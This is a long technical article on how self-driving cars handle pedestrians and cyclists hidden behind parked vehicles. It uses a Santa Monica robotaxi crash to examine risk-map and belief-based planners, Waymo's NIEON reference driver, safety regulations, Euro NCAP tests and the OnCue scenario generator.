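Jia and colleagues instead train a network to estimate where hidden vehicles are likely to cause trouble. The approach could in principle also cover pedestrians.

Their training data contains few rare events, a problem for all learned driving systems. They therefore place imaginary vehicles in lanes the car cannot see and generate their movements with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data. They then steer these vehicles towards conflict with the car while keeping them near the road. From the results, they build a map of half-metre squares and give each square a risk value based on how many predicted paths cross it and how many bring another vehicle close to the car. A faster network learns to estimate these values from the road layout and the area the car can see.

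The planner adds the following cost to its usual penalties for rough driving, lack of progress and closeness to visible obstacles:

C = Σ Rᵢ·vᵢ²

Here Rᵢ is the risk at point i on the planned path, and vᵢ is the car's speed there. Because the speed is squared, halving it cuts the penalty by three-quarters. In a simplified version, the only other penalty is (v − v₀)², for departing from a preferred speed v₀, and the two have equal weight. The best speed is then v₀/(1 + R). A car that would otherwise drive at 17 mph slows to 15 mph when R = 0.13 and to 8.5 mph when R = 1, the top of the scale.

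This makes driving smoother than a strict limit would, because the speed changes gradually with the risk and the full planner also penalises abrupt changes in speed. But it doesn't guarantee that the car can stop for a particular person. If the network gives a dangerous gap a low value, the car will hardly slow for it.

Jia and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and compared planners on 100 others. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car would hit another road user. The third column gives the number of frames, each a tenth of a second long, in which this time was below three seconds.

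| Planner | Average minimum time to collision | Frames below 3 s | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | 3.59 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Predicts hidden vehicles' paths | 4.32 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Speed limit from reachable sets | 4.37 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, recorded scenes only | 4.91 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Risk map with generated scenes | 7.72 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

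The generated scenes greatly improved the same network, which suggests that recordings alone contained too few dangerous encounters to learn from. The planner based on reachable sets had the best risk score, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its cautious speeds explain this.

The test was open-loop. Each planner controlled only its speed along a recorded path, so it could not move sideways for a better view, and the other vehicles did not respond. The comparison also lacks travel times and a measure of passenger comfort, so it does not show how much delay the extra safety caused. A car that stopped well back and waited could score very well on time to collision.

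### Beliefs that change as the view opens

All these planners slow down for a person who may not exist. As the car moves forward and sees more of the hidden area, it should become more or less confident that someone is there. Let b be the probability it gives to a hidden pedestrian, and h the probability that a pedestrian, if present, would still be out of sight. If the car sees nobody, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

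b′ = b·h / (b·h + 1 − b)

Suppose the car starts with a 20% probability that a child is hidden from view. If it then sees half of the places where she might be standing and they are empty, the probability falls to about 11%. If it sees nine-tenths of them and they are all empty, the probability falls to about 2%, and the car can speed up.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) presents a planner based on this principle. The planner keeps 100 guesses, called particles, about the hidden area. Each guess includes whether a pedestrian is there and, if so, where she is and how she is moving. The planner gives more weight to guesses that fit what the car's sensors detect.

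A simple version of this can wrongly rule out a hidden pedestrian. Suppose one guess has the girl walking out from behind an SUV, so that she should be visible two seconds later. When she does not appear, the program lowers the weight of that guess. After a few rounds it treats the space behind the SUV as empty, even though the car's sensors still cannot see there and she may just be standing still. In one simulated run, the estimated probability of a pedestrian fell to zero in this way, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian when she came out. Chen and colleagues prevent this by moving such a guess back to its starting position for as long as that position remains hidden.

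The planner also tests its options against unlikely behaviour. For a chosen share of the guesses, it imagines that the pedestrian suddenly speeds up, turns back or freezes. It then samples possible sequences of steering and acceleration and favours those with the lowest value of

G = −E[ln P(outcome)] − H(visibility)

P is highest for the outcomes the designers want, such as driving at the preferred speed without a collision, and E is the average over the guesses. H measures how uncertain the car is about whether a pedestrian will be visible from a future position. Subtracting H rewards movements that are likely to show whether a pedestrian is there, so the car may move sideways to see past the obstruction, even when that means making less progress.

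The researchers tested the planner in a closed-loop simulation with five kinds of pedestrian, including one who hesitates and one who rushes out when the car is already near. Each result in the table comes from 600 runs, and the passing times include only runs without a collision.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average passing time |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to visible pedestrians only | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
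| Always slows to a fixed low speed | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Belief-based, starting at 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| Belief-based, starting at 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| Belief-based, starting at 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| Belief-based, starting at 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The belief-based planner that starts at 40% took as long to pass as the fixed slowdown but had fewer than a third as many collisions. The fixed slowdown did especially badly when the pedestrian rushed out, colliding in 86.7% of those runs. The planner trained by reinforcement learning never hit pedestrians who rushed out, apparently because it had learned to swerve quickly round the obstruction. But it followed nearly the same path every time and did much worse with pedestrians who changed their minds.

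Raising the starting belief from 0% to 80% added about 2.2 seconds to the passing time. Chen and colleagues set the share of guesses of unusual behaviour at 30% for the belief-based results above. With a starting belief of 80%, raising that share from zero to 80% cut collisions from 9.5% to 2.3% but also increased the passing time from 8.0 to 9.1 seconds. A couple of seconds matters little outside a school, but on a street with 20 such obstructions the total delay would exceed 40 seconds. The researchers did not measure comfort but plan to study it with users.

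The starting beliefs are also much higher than realistic estimates would usually be. All five scenarios include a pedestrian, so a planner that starts at 80% is nearly right. On a real street, the chance that a particular stopped SUV hides someone about to run out is probably far below 20%, even near a school. A planner given a realistic estimate might hardly slow down unless its designers gave a collision much more weight relative to lost time. The simulation does not show how a planner with that weighting would behave on streets where nobody appears.

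The planner must be given its starting belief. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could estimate it from the surroundings, for example by giving a high probability when a bus has stopped at a crosswalk, but they have not tested this. Before the car reached the Suburban on 24th Street, such a model would have needed to infer from the school, the hour, the guard and the queue that a child might be hidden from view.

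## What a careful human driver would have done

In its statement on the Santa Monica crash, Waymo cites a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The robotaxi hit her at under 6 mph, and the company presents the difference as proof of a safety benefit.

The statement gives no calculation and does not name the model. The model is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Waymo uses NIEON as a reference driver, a defined model of a competent human that evaluators compare an ADS against. Waymo's researchers point out that no real person drives like this, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

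### A response time based on surprise

Older research often assigned drivers fixed response times. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, cite an influential set of values: 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. They argue against fixed values because response times depend heavily on the situation. In experiments where a car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and differences in how the scenes were set up explained 88% of the variation between studies.

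It can also be hard to say when to start measuring the driver's reaction time. If a car on a side road fails to give way, the driver on the main road may have had it in view for several seconds before anything seemed wrong.

NIEON measures response time from the first surprise. The simulated driver first expects something to happen, for example that the car ahead will keep going. Evidence against that expectation builds up until it crosses a threshold, and the driver then brakes or swerves. If the car ahead brakes hard, the evidence builds quickly and the driver responds early.

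To turn this into numbers, people watched videos of real crashes and near-crashes and marked two moments in each. T₁ is the first surprising evidence, and T₂ is the point at which the danger has become clear. The response time, measured from T₁, is then

response time = m + k·(T₂ − T₁)

Engström and colleagues fitted this line to 36 rear-end conflicts in which the driver was watching the road, and found m = 0.63 seconds and k = 0.47. A driver therefore responds in 0.63 seconds to an event that is immediately unmistakable, and in about 1.6 seconds to one that takes two seconds to become clear. These times include moving the foot to the brake pedal and any delay before the car starts to slow.

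Thirty-six events is a small sample, and the researchers call their exact threshold for T₂ somewhat arbitrary. Rear-end conflicts also differ from a child running into the road, though Waymo has since fitted the same kind of model to other situations using more data.

When a child comes out from behind an SUV, T₂ follows T₁ almost immediately, so the response time would be close to its minimum. But the method always starts the driver with the belief that the scene will continue normally, which here means that nobody will come out. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time would be less sure of that. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that response timing always depends on prior belief, and that a driver who slows for something expected may not be responding to a surprise. Their simple model leaves out such differences between drivers.

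### NIEON's record in reconstructed crashes

Once NIEON responds, its deceleration grows by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes about 0.28 seconds. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, took these values from human crashes and near-crashes. For each emergency, they simulate braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. Waymo then uses whichever response turns out best. This favours the simulated human, since a real driver has to pick a direction without knowing the outcome.

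Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes, and 72 were suitable for simulation with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 16 of the simulations, another road user did something surprising and the Waymo car had to brake hard or swerve. The researchers then replayed those 16 with NIEON.

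| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made the outcome less severe in five of the six collisions it failed to prevent. The version that Scanlon and colleagues published through the engineering society SAE in April 2026 gives the same results.

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence that Waymo's software reacts better than an attentive human. Waymo also ran the simulations itself, although it made them harder for its software by assuming that every part ran unusually slowly. The study better supports the conclusion that NIEON is a demanding standard. An always-attentive driver would have removed most of the serious injury risk in these conflicts, and many of the original drivers were impaired.

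Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company ran its software through more than 13,000 simulated emergencies before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The scenarios fell into 35 groups, and in each group the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. NIEON responds faster in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests stricter. In some scenarios, parked or double-parked vehicles hide a pedestrian, and in one a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

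The software passed, but preparing for rare events remained difficult. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver taking over on the road and found that its scenarios had not covered 106 of them.

### The simulated human arrives at the robotaxi's speed

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance, which means driving so that emergencies seldom arise, from collision avoidance, which means braking hard or swerving once an emergency has begun. Their examples of conflict avoidance include keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions". NIEON models only collision avoidance. Until the conflict begins, it drives exactly as the ADS did, including at the same speed.

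Having the human and the robotaxi reach the emergency at the same speed makes sense, because otherwise an evaluator could not tell how much of the difference in outcome came from their reactions. But if Waymo used NIEON as published, the human in its comparison was already driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared. The 14-mph figure then compares only reactions from that speed and cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

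The published speeds give an estimate of how much earlier the robotaxi braked. With steady braking at 8 m/s², a car slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph brakes for about 3.2 metres before contact, and one slowing to 14 mph brakes for about 1.2 metres. The robotaxi therefore started braking about two metres earlier, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

If Waymo's figures are right, that quarter of a second made a real difference to the girl. A human driver could have made up for it by approaching more slowly. The table uses one of the earlier illustrative cases, in which she came into view 5.4 metres ahead and the robotaxi took 0.3 seconds to respond. The human driver responds a quarter of a second later and brakes equally hard.

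| Approach speed | Contact speed, attentive human | Contact speed, robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 10 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | 6 to 7 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

On these assumptions, a driver with slower reactions would have avoided the girl by approaching at 13 mph. If the robotaxi's response time was between zero and one second, the highest speed from which the driver could have stopped in time is between about 12 and 14 mph. The calculation treats the girl as standing still, so it is only a rough guide.

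The same limitation applies when NIEON is used as the standard that Waymo's software must meet. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars drive past every parked SUV 5 mph faster. NIEON would have the same extra speed, so both would have more collisions and the software might still meet the standard. An update that made the cars more cautious would also make the test easier for NIEON, so the comparison would show little improvement.

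Kusano and colleagues describe one such case, in which a new release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, where the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. Simulated collisions increased, even though Waymo judged the new behaviour more conservative. The change also altered when NIEON began its own evasive manoeuvre. Waymo kept the release after looking at the individual scenarios. It describes this testing as one of several methods it uses to decide whether a system is ready.

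### Critics of the comparison and a newer model

A week after Waymo's statement, the Los Angeles Times printed *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively* (Debes, 2026), a letter from Jack Debes, a retired accident reconstructionist in Santa Monica. He accepts that the car braked well but thinks the comparison "misses the point", because neither a human nor a robot should have been driving at 17 mph there. He calculates that a car approaching at 16 mph would probably have stopped just within the 15.5 feet (4.7 metres) available. He proposes 10 mph for passing stopped cars.

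He does not explain in his letter how he arrived at the distance, but his 16 mph agrees with the estimate from the two published speeds. His broader rule is that a driver passing a stopped car should be able to stop within that car's length. If the car is five metres long, a vehicle that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can do this from about 15 mph. A person who takes a second to respond could drive no faster than about 9 mph, so 10 mph is reasonable for humans but cautious for a robotaxi.

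*Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a College Towns post by a blogger who generally supports automated cars and visited the school after the crash, argues that traffic there should creep at drop-off time, even if drivers find it annoying. It also claims that the robotaxi broke a 15-mph limit, but the NTSB places the collision just beyond that zone. More usefully, it notes that stop signs about 50 yards apart make it hard for anyone to go much faster than 20 mph, so 17 mph may have been fairly normal there. Some critics went further and called for Waymo to suspend its service, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

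In its published reply to such criticism, Waymo essentially repeats its original statement without explaining why 17 mph was the right speed. It could make a stronger case by using data from its cars, which Kusano and colleagues say already record the behaviour of surrounding traffic, to measure how fast human drivers pass schools at drop-off time. If most of them drove at 22 mph, the robotaxi would look cautious by comparison, though it might still be faster than the most careful drivers.

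In June 2026, Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with the Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD could in principle address the question of speed. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. ReD models a driver who keeps updating their beliefs as a scene develops, allows for uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses between braking, swerving and doing both. Waymo says it can also represent "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. ReD needs no manual marking of videos, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. Researchers elsewhere can use the code for non-commercial work.

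*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a model built on the same theory with human drivers in three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that drifts across the line, and a conflict at an intersection. When the researchers removed the gradual build-up of evidence, the model responded much faster than people do, but this was not always safer. When the oncoming car drifted only slightly across the line, the altered model usually crashed, mostly because it braked too early.

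All three situations involve another vehicle, so they do not show how such a model would behave beside a queue of cars that might hide a child. Waymo's announcement does not apply ReD to Santa Monica. A useful test would start the model well before it reaches the Suburban, let it choose its own speed, and give it the school, the time of day and the queue as evidence. Unlike the 14-mph figure, the model's speed on reaching the gap would then be a prediction about careful driving.

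### Careful drivers in official rules

Regulators need reference drivers too. Kusano and colleagues quote an example from the international standard ISO 34502, which requires an ADS to prevent any accident that a model of a "competent and careful human driver" could have prevented. To apply this requirement, someone has to decide what such a driver would do.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads. The first version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph). The regulation's guidance includes a model of a skilled driver for judging which collisions a system should avoid. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The deceleration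 then rises to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², over 0.6 seconds.

If the same delays applied to a child 5.4 metres ahead, this driver would travel 8.7 metres at 17 mph before braking and would hit her without slowing down. A robotaxi could look even better against this driver than it does against NIEON. The driver in Regulation 157 is not presented as suitable for city streets, and Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed response times in general because such times may not hold in situations unlike those the data came from.

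The regulation's guidance also includes a second model, which assumes that the driver can anticipate a collision and brake in proportion to the risk, but only for vehicles already in view. The regulation's pedestrian requirement is similarly limited to someone who crosses unobstructed at no more than 5 km/h. That makes sense on roads that exclude pedestrians, but it provides no standard for driving past a school.

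The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems has a much wider scope, including driverless vehicles in cities. Its draft requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to support that with a documented safety case, and authorities would check it through audits, tests and monitoring on the road. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote on the regulation for June 2026. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could realistically apply from early 2027 at the earliest.

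Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, sets a similar standard. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. In late 2026 the full authorisation system was not yet in force. The government planned to introduce it in the second half of 2027.

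The British wording has an advantage over a fixed response time because courts have long judged human drivers, including their speed before an emergency, by what a competent and careful driver would do. Under the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, drivers should go slowly near schools and expect children to step out. A court can decide after a crash whether 17 mph was slow enough, but an engineer has to choose a speed beforehand. Neither the act nor the draft UN regulation gives one for a queue of cars outside a school.

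### Assumptions about people who are out of sight

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to provide such numbers. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017 as a set of mathematical rules for driving. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front, and another requires care where visibility is limited. Scanlon and colleagues class RSS as a model of conflict avoidance, because a car that follows it should always be able to avoid a collision if other road users behave as assumed.

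Where a pedestrian may be hidden, RSS requires the car to drive slowly enough to avoid hitting someone who comes out at any speed up to a reasonable limit. If the person moves faster than that, the car is not responsible for the collision under RSS. This works much like the reachable sets described earlier, except that the limit on people's speed is explicitly agreed.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed limit on pedestrian speed. At 17 mph, the robotaxi would have needed a gap of about 2.3 metres to allow for a child running out at 3 m/s. For people walking out at 1.5 m/s, the same formula requires only about 1.2 metres. Whether a pass counts as careful could therefore depend on which speed is assumed. Near a school, a limit that rules out running children is hard to defend.

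IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as their highest speed, their hardest acceleration or braking, and how quickly they respond. The highest speed is especially important for someone out of sight. The standard does not fix the values, so developers and regulators can adapt them to local conditions. Two companies could therefore both follow it and still pass the same queue at quite different speeds. To compare them, a regulator would have to ask each company what speed it assumes for a hidden child and what evidence supports that figure.

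### Euro NCAP's child behind parked cars

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, runs a physical test that resembles the Santa Monica crash. A child-sized dummy comes out from behind parked cars on the kerb side and crosses at 5 km/h (about 3 mph). Testers time its movement so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car didn't brake. They repeat the test with the car travelling at different speeds, up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

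The test is for automatic emergency braking, which most new cars have. A driver or a robot holds the car at a set speed until the automatic brakes come on, so a system that would have slowed for the parked cars gets no credit for it.

Whether reaction alone is enough depends on how long the dummy is visible. Suppose the parked cars stand one metre to the side of the tested car, which is 1.8 metres wide. The dummy then takes about 1.4 seconds to travel the 1.9 metres from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the car's path. At 60 km/h, the car covers 22.8 metres in that time. If it responds within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 22.4 metres.

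A car that reacts quickly enough can therefore pass the test without anticipating anything, though with very little margin at the top speed. If it took half a second to respond at that speed, it would hit the dummy at about 24 km/h (15 mph). At 40 km/h, it would stop almost two metres short even with that response time.

Until the end of 2025, Euro NCAP scored cars differently depending on the test speed. At speeds up to 40 km/h, a car earned full points for avoiding the dummy and some points for slowing down. At higher speeds, it earned the points if it slowed by at least 20 km/h, so a car tested at 60 km/h could score even if it hit the dummy at 40 km/h (25 mph).

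In 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings into four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The child test belongs to crash avoidance, so the car still earns points for what it does after the dummy appears.

The test is also easier than Santa Monica in one respect, because the dummy moves at little more than a walking pace and the girl was running. In the illustrative case where she appeared 5.4 metres ahead, the robotaxi would have reached her in about 0.7 seconds without braking, roughly half the time a car has in the test at any test speed. If the dummy moved at 3 m/s, it would reach the middle of the car's path in about 0.63 seconds, and a car approaching at 60 km/h would hit it at just under 50 km/h (31 mph), even with a response time of 0.3 seconds. To stop in time with the same brakes and response time, the car would have to approach at no more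 than about 19 km/h (12 mph).

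## Hidden cyclists and pedestrians in a test that sets when they appear

Euro NCAP's testers control when the dummy comes into view, which nobody does for cyclists and pedestrians on a real street. On 6 February 2024, for example, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco hit a cyclist who came out from behind a truck.

Waymo's crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-7075* (2024), says that the robotaxi had stopped at a four-way stop. An oncoming delivery truck had reached its stop sign first and was in the middle of the intersection when the robotaxi set off. As the robotaxi passed the back of the truck, a cyclist who had been riding behind the truck came into view, turning sharply left across the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the cyclist, who reported minor injuries. According to Waymo, the cyclist had entered the intersection without stopping or yielding.

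Waymo's public statement, quoted in full by Wessling (2024) in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident*, suggests that the truck had already gone through the intersection when the car moved. If the truck was still in the intersection, the car started towards a space it could not see into, and waiting a second or two might have given it a clear view. According to a Reuters report copied in the AI Incident Database, California's Department of Motor Vehicles was reviewing the collision at the time.

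The crash report lists a speed of 11 mph, from which a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about three metres to stop. If the cyclist appeared four metres ahead, a car reacting that quickly could have stopped in time. If the cyclist appeared only two metres ahead, the car would have had to enter the intersection later or more slowly to avoid the collision. Neither account gives the distance at which the cyclist appeared, and nobody can repeat the collision without the truck in the way to see what the car would have done.

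### How OnCue builds an encounter

A simulation can repeat an encounter and change when the hidden person appears. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserts a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, called the target, into recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, because the recordings alone contain too few suitable cases. The researchers replayed 33,648 recordings with a standard car in place of the original one and found only three conflicts with a hidden road user that met their conditions. These left the car 4.0 to 6.7 seconds to respond, far longer than in Santa Monica.

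When a target becomes visible depends on where the observing car is, so a fast planner and a slow one would first see the same cyclist at different times. Ma and colleagues therefore measure all times against a fixed reference car, separate from the car under test. The reference car follows the recorded route using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), obeys speed limits and signals, and responds to the recorded traffic. It ignores the target, so it always drives into the planned conflict.

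The program builds each encounter backwards from the collision:

1. It picks a contact point on the reference car's route and notes the time t_c at which the car gets there.
2. It subtracts the requested reaction window W to get the exposure time, t_e = t_c − W.
3. It finds the first point on the target's route that the reference car could see at t_e.
4. It works back to a starting place from which the target can reach that point unseen, for example behind a parked van or in a queue.
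5. A motion model trained on recorded traffic generates 64 possible paths through the two timed points, and the program selects one that passes its checks.

The target counts as visible when a straight line from the reference car's sensor, 2.3 metres above the ground, reaches part of it within 80 metres. This must hold for three frames in a row, each a tenth of a second long. The planners receive the positions of road users rather than camera images, so the test covers planning but not perception.

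The test must control both when a cyclist appears and when the cyclist reaches the contact point, not just the window between them. If both happen half a second late, the window is exactly as requested, but the surrounding traffic has moved, and an oncoming car may now fill the space that the tested car could have swerved into. Ma and colleagues therefore check both times. Depending on the kind of target, between 90.1% and 96.6% of the valid paths are within 0.2 seconds of each requested time.

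Most requests fail before that stage because the street has no suitable hiding place or the target would have to move impossibly fast. The program found a starting place for 22.6% of the pedestrian requests, 16.5% of the cyclist requests and 13.4% of the vehicle requests. It allows pedestrians to move at up to 12.3 m/s, which was Usain Bolt's top speed.

Existing programs for creating dangerous scenarios do not accept a requested exposure time. On 2,624 vehicle requests, OnCue matched the requested window in 92.8% of cases, and the best existing program did so in 42.1%. This comparison favours OnCue because the researchers chose requests for which OnCue had already produced a valid path. Across all 6,054 vehicle requests in that part of the data for which OnCue had found a starting place, the figures were 40.2% and 27.3%.

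### Labels for what was still possible

For each encounter, another program searches for a manoeuvre that would have kept the reference car safe. Each manoeuvre combines a change of speed, such as gentle braking, hard braking or accelerating, with a sideways movement, such as a half-metre shift, a swerve and return, or a lane change. The program first tries 288 manoeuvres, and goes on to the full set of 1,316 if none of the 288 is safe when started at exposure. It simulates each one with a car model that can brake at up to 8.3 m/s², the same limit as NIEON, Waymo's reference driver. A manoeuvre is safe if the car stays on the road, avoids the target and does not cause a collision with anyone else.

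The program runs the search from two starting times. One is the exposure time. The other is the earlier moment at which the target would have come into view if the truck or van hiding it had been transparent. The results determine the label:

- **Reactive:** at least one manoeuvre started at exposure is safe.
- **Anticipatory:** no manoeuvre started at exposure is safe, but at least one started at the earlier moment is.
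- **Unresolved:** the search finds no safe manoeuvre from either time.

Encounters with too little recorded traffic to decide get no judgement.

Suppose a cyclist crosses from behind a truck, and parked cars and oncoming traffic leave no room to swerve, so the car can only brake. If the truck were transparent, the cyclist would be in view 2.5 seconds before contact. The table uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a 0.3-second delay before the brakes take hold.

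| Reference car's speed | Reaction window | Distance left at exposure | Distance needed to stop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 2 s | 26.8 m | 15.3 m | Reactive |
| 30 mph | 1 s | 13.4 m | 15.3 m | Anticipatory |
| 24 mph | 1 s | 10.7 m | 10.4 m | Reactive |

In the second row, a car that braked at exposure would reach the contact point about 0.3 seconds late, still travelling at 12 mph. A cyclist riding at 4 m/s would have moved only 1.2 metres further and would still be in the way. If the truck were transparent, the car would have 33.5 metres to stop, so the encounter is Anticipatory.

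The last row has the same window as the second, but the reference car is 20% slower and can stop in time. An Anticipatory label therefore depends on the reference car's speed as well as on the hazard. To test this, Ma and colleagues regenerated the encounters with the reference car's preferred speed cut by 20%. Of the encounters labelled Anticipatory, 47.0% of those with cyclists kept the label, as did 53.7% of those with pedestrians and 79.5% of those with vehicles. Nearly all the others became Reactive. So in about half of the cyclist and pedestrian encounters that seemed to require anticipation, driving 20% slower would have left time to react.

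Fewer than 0.5% of the Reactive labels changed in the same trial. The search's main idealisation is that the program knows what everyone will do next and responds without delay, but the labels also hold up fairly well when the response is delayed. Of 484 Reactive tests, 85.1% still had a safe manoeuvre when the response started 0.3 seconds late, and 78.1% did at 0.5 seconds. The attentive human in Engström and colleagues' model takes slightly longer than 0.5 seconds to respond.

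Anticipatory labels are also less certain because a search can only find manoeuvres on its list. When Ma and colleagues extended the list from 288 to 1,316 manoeuvres, about 8% of the Anticipatory labels became Reactive. A longer list would probably change a few more.

The same search could settle part of the question about the San Francisco cyclist. Waymo's log should contain the positions and speeds at the moment the cyclist appeared, though the company has not published them.

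### Collisions with the target hidden and visible

Ma and colleagues ran five planners in closed-loop simulation on 644 tests, 145 of them Anticipatory. Three of the planners are versions of IDM. The basic version responds only to visible road users, the conservative version aims for 30% of the basic version's speed, and the occlusion-aware version slows for imaginary road users in likely hiding places. PDM-Closed generates several possible paths and picks the one with the best score. LatentDriver is a learned planner.

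Each planner drove every test twice. In one run its input left out any road user hidden by something else, and in the other it included them as if the obstruction were transparent. These are the collision rates on the Anticipatory tests, with the distance each planner covered in four seconds when the researchers removed the target:

| Planner | Pedestrian hidden | Pedestrian visible | Cyclist hidden | Cyclist visible | Distance, pedestrian tests | Distance, cyclist tests |
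|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic IDM | 100.0% | 7.2% | 100.0% | 26.8% | 40.9 m | 42.8 m |
| Conservative IDM | 11.6% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 14.4% | 23.9 m | 24.1 m |
| Occlusion-aware IDM | 23.7% | 7.2% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 17.1 m | 20.8 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 87.9% | 61.8% | 41.1 m | 42.6 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 45.6 m | 45.6 m |

The basic IDM hit every hidden target. This follows almost directly from the labels, because IDM drives much like the reference car, which had no safe response left in these tests once the target appeared. Its collision rate dropped to 7.2% for visible pedestrians, which shows how much seeing them earlier helped. PDM-Closed still hit more than half of the pedestrians and cyclists it could see, so something other than the obstruction caused many of its collisions.

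The conservative IDM and the occlusion-aware planner both avoided most collisions but covered much less distance. On the pedestrian tests, the conservative IDM averaged about 13 mph and the basic IDM about 23 mph. The occlusion-aware planner averaged just under 10 mph but hit more pedestrians than the conservative IDM, so on these streets, slowing for likely hiding places did worse than driving slowly all the time. The occlusion-aware planner compared better in the tests with hidden vehicles, where it covered 49.3 metres to the conservative IDM's 36.7, though it collided in 16.0% of the tests compared with 11.1%.

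A slow car can also arrive after the cyclist has gone and never encounter the hazard. Ma and colleagues therefore report a stricter measure, which counts a run as a success only if the car meets the target on time and drives safely throughout. By that measure, the conservative IDM succeeded in 6.1% of the pedestrian tests and 24.0% of the cyclist tests. In 32 of the Anticipatory tests, a cyclist waited behind an obstruction before setting off. The conservative IDM hit the cyclist in two of these tests when the cyclist set off at a fixed time, and in seven when the cyclist waited for the car to approach.

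LatentDriver had the same collision rate whether the target was hidden or visible, but this does not show that it ignores hidden road users. Its input covers only an area of 80 by 20 metres around the car, and Ma and colleagues think a cyclist approaching from the side may remain outside that area even when nothing blocks the view.

The tests are also a weak measure of whether a planner can respond to cues. The program places targets wherever the geometry allows, whether or not a school or crossing guard is nearby, and every test contains a target. A planner that is cautious everywhere will therefore avoid more collisions than one that is cautious only near schools. The distance without a target shows how much that caution reduces progress, but not whether the planner slowed in sensible places.

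### Why a collision with a hidden road user may still be a late reaction

Evaluators have tried to find failures of anticipation by running a test twice. OCC-Gen, an earlier generator of hidden hazards, keeps a collision if it happens when the other vehicle is hidden but not when the planner can see that vehicle from the start. The reasoning seems sound, since removing the obstruction prevents the crash.

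Ma and colleagues applied this filter to PDM-Closed on 515 separate candidate tests, and it kept 56 collisions. Of these, 35 (62.5%) were Reactive, 20 were Anticipatory and one was Unresolved. In the Reactive encounters, the reference car could still have avoided the target by acting after it appeared.

The filter shows that PDM-Closed would have avoided these collisions with more time, but not whether a better driver could have avoided them in the time available. Suppose a planner needs three seconds to avoid a cyclist whom another car could avoid in one. If the cyclist stays hidden until two seconds before contact, the planner will collide, and showing the cyclist earlier will prevent the collision. The fault is still that the planner reacts slowly or badly. An engineer who blamed the collision on a lack of anticipation might make the car slow down for every parked van without fixing how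 it reacts.

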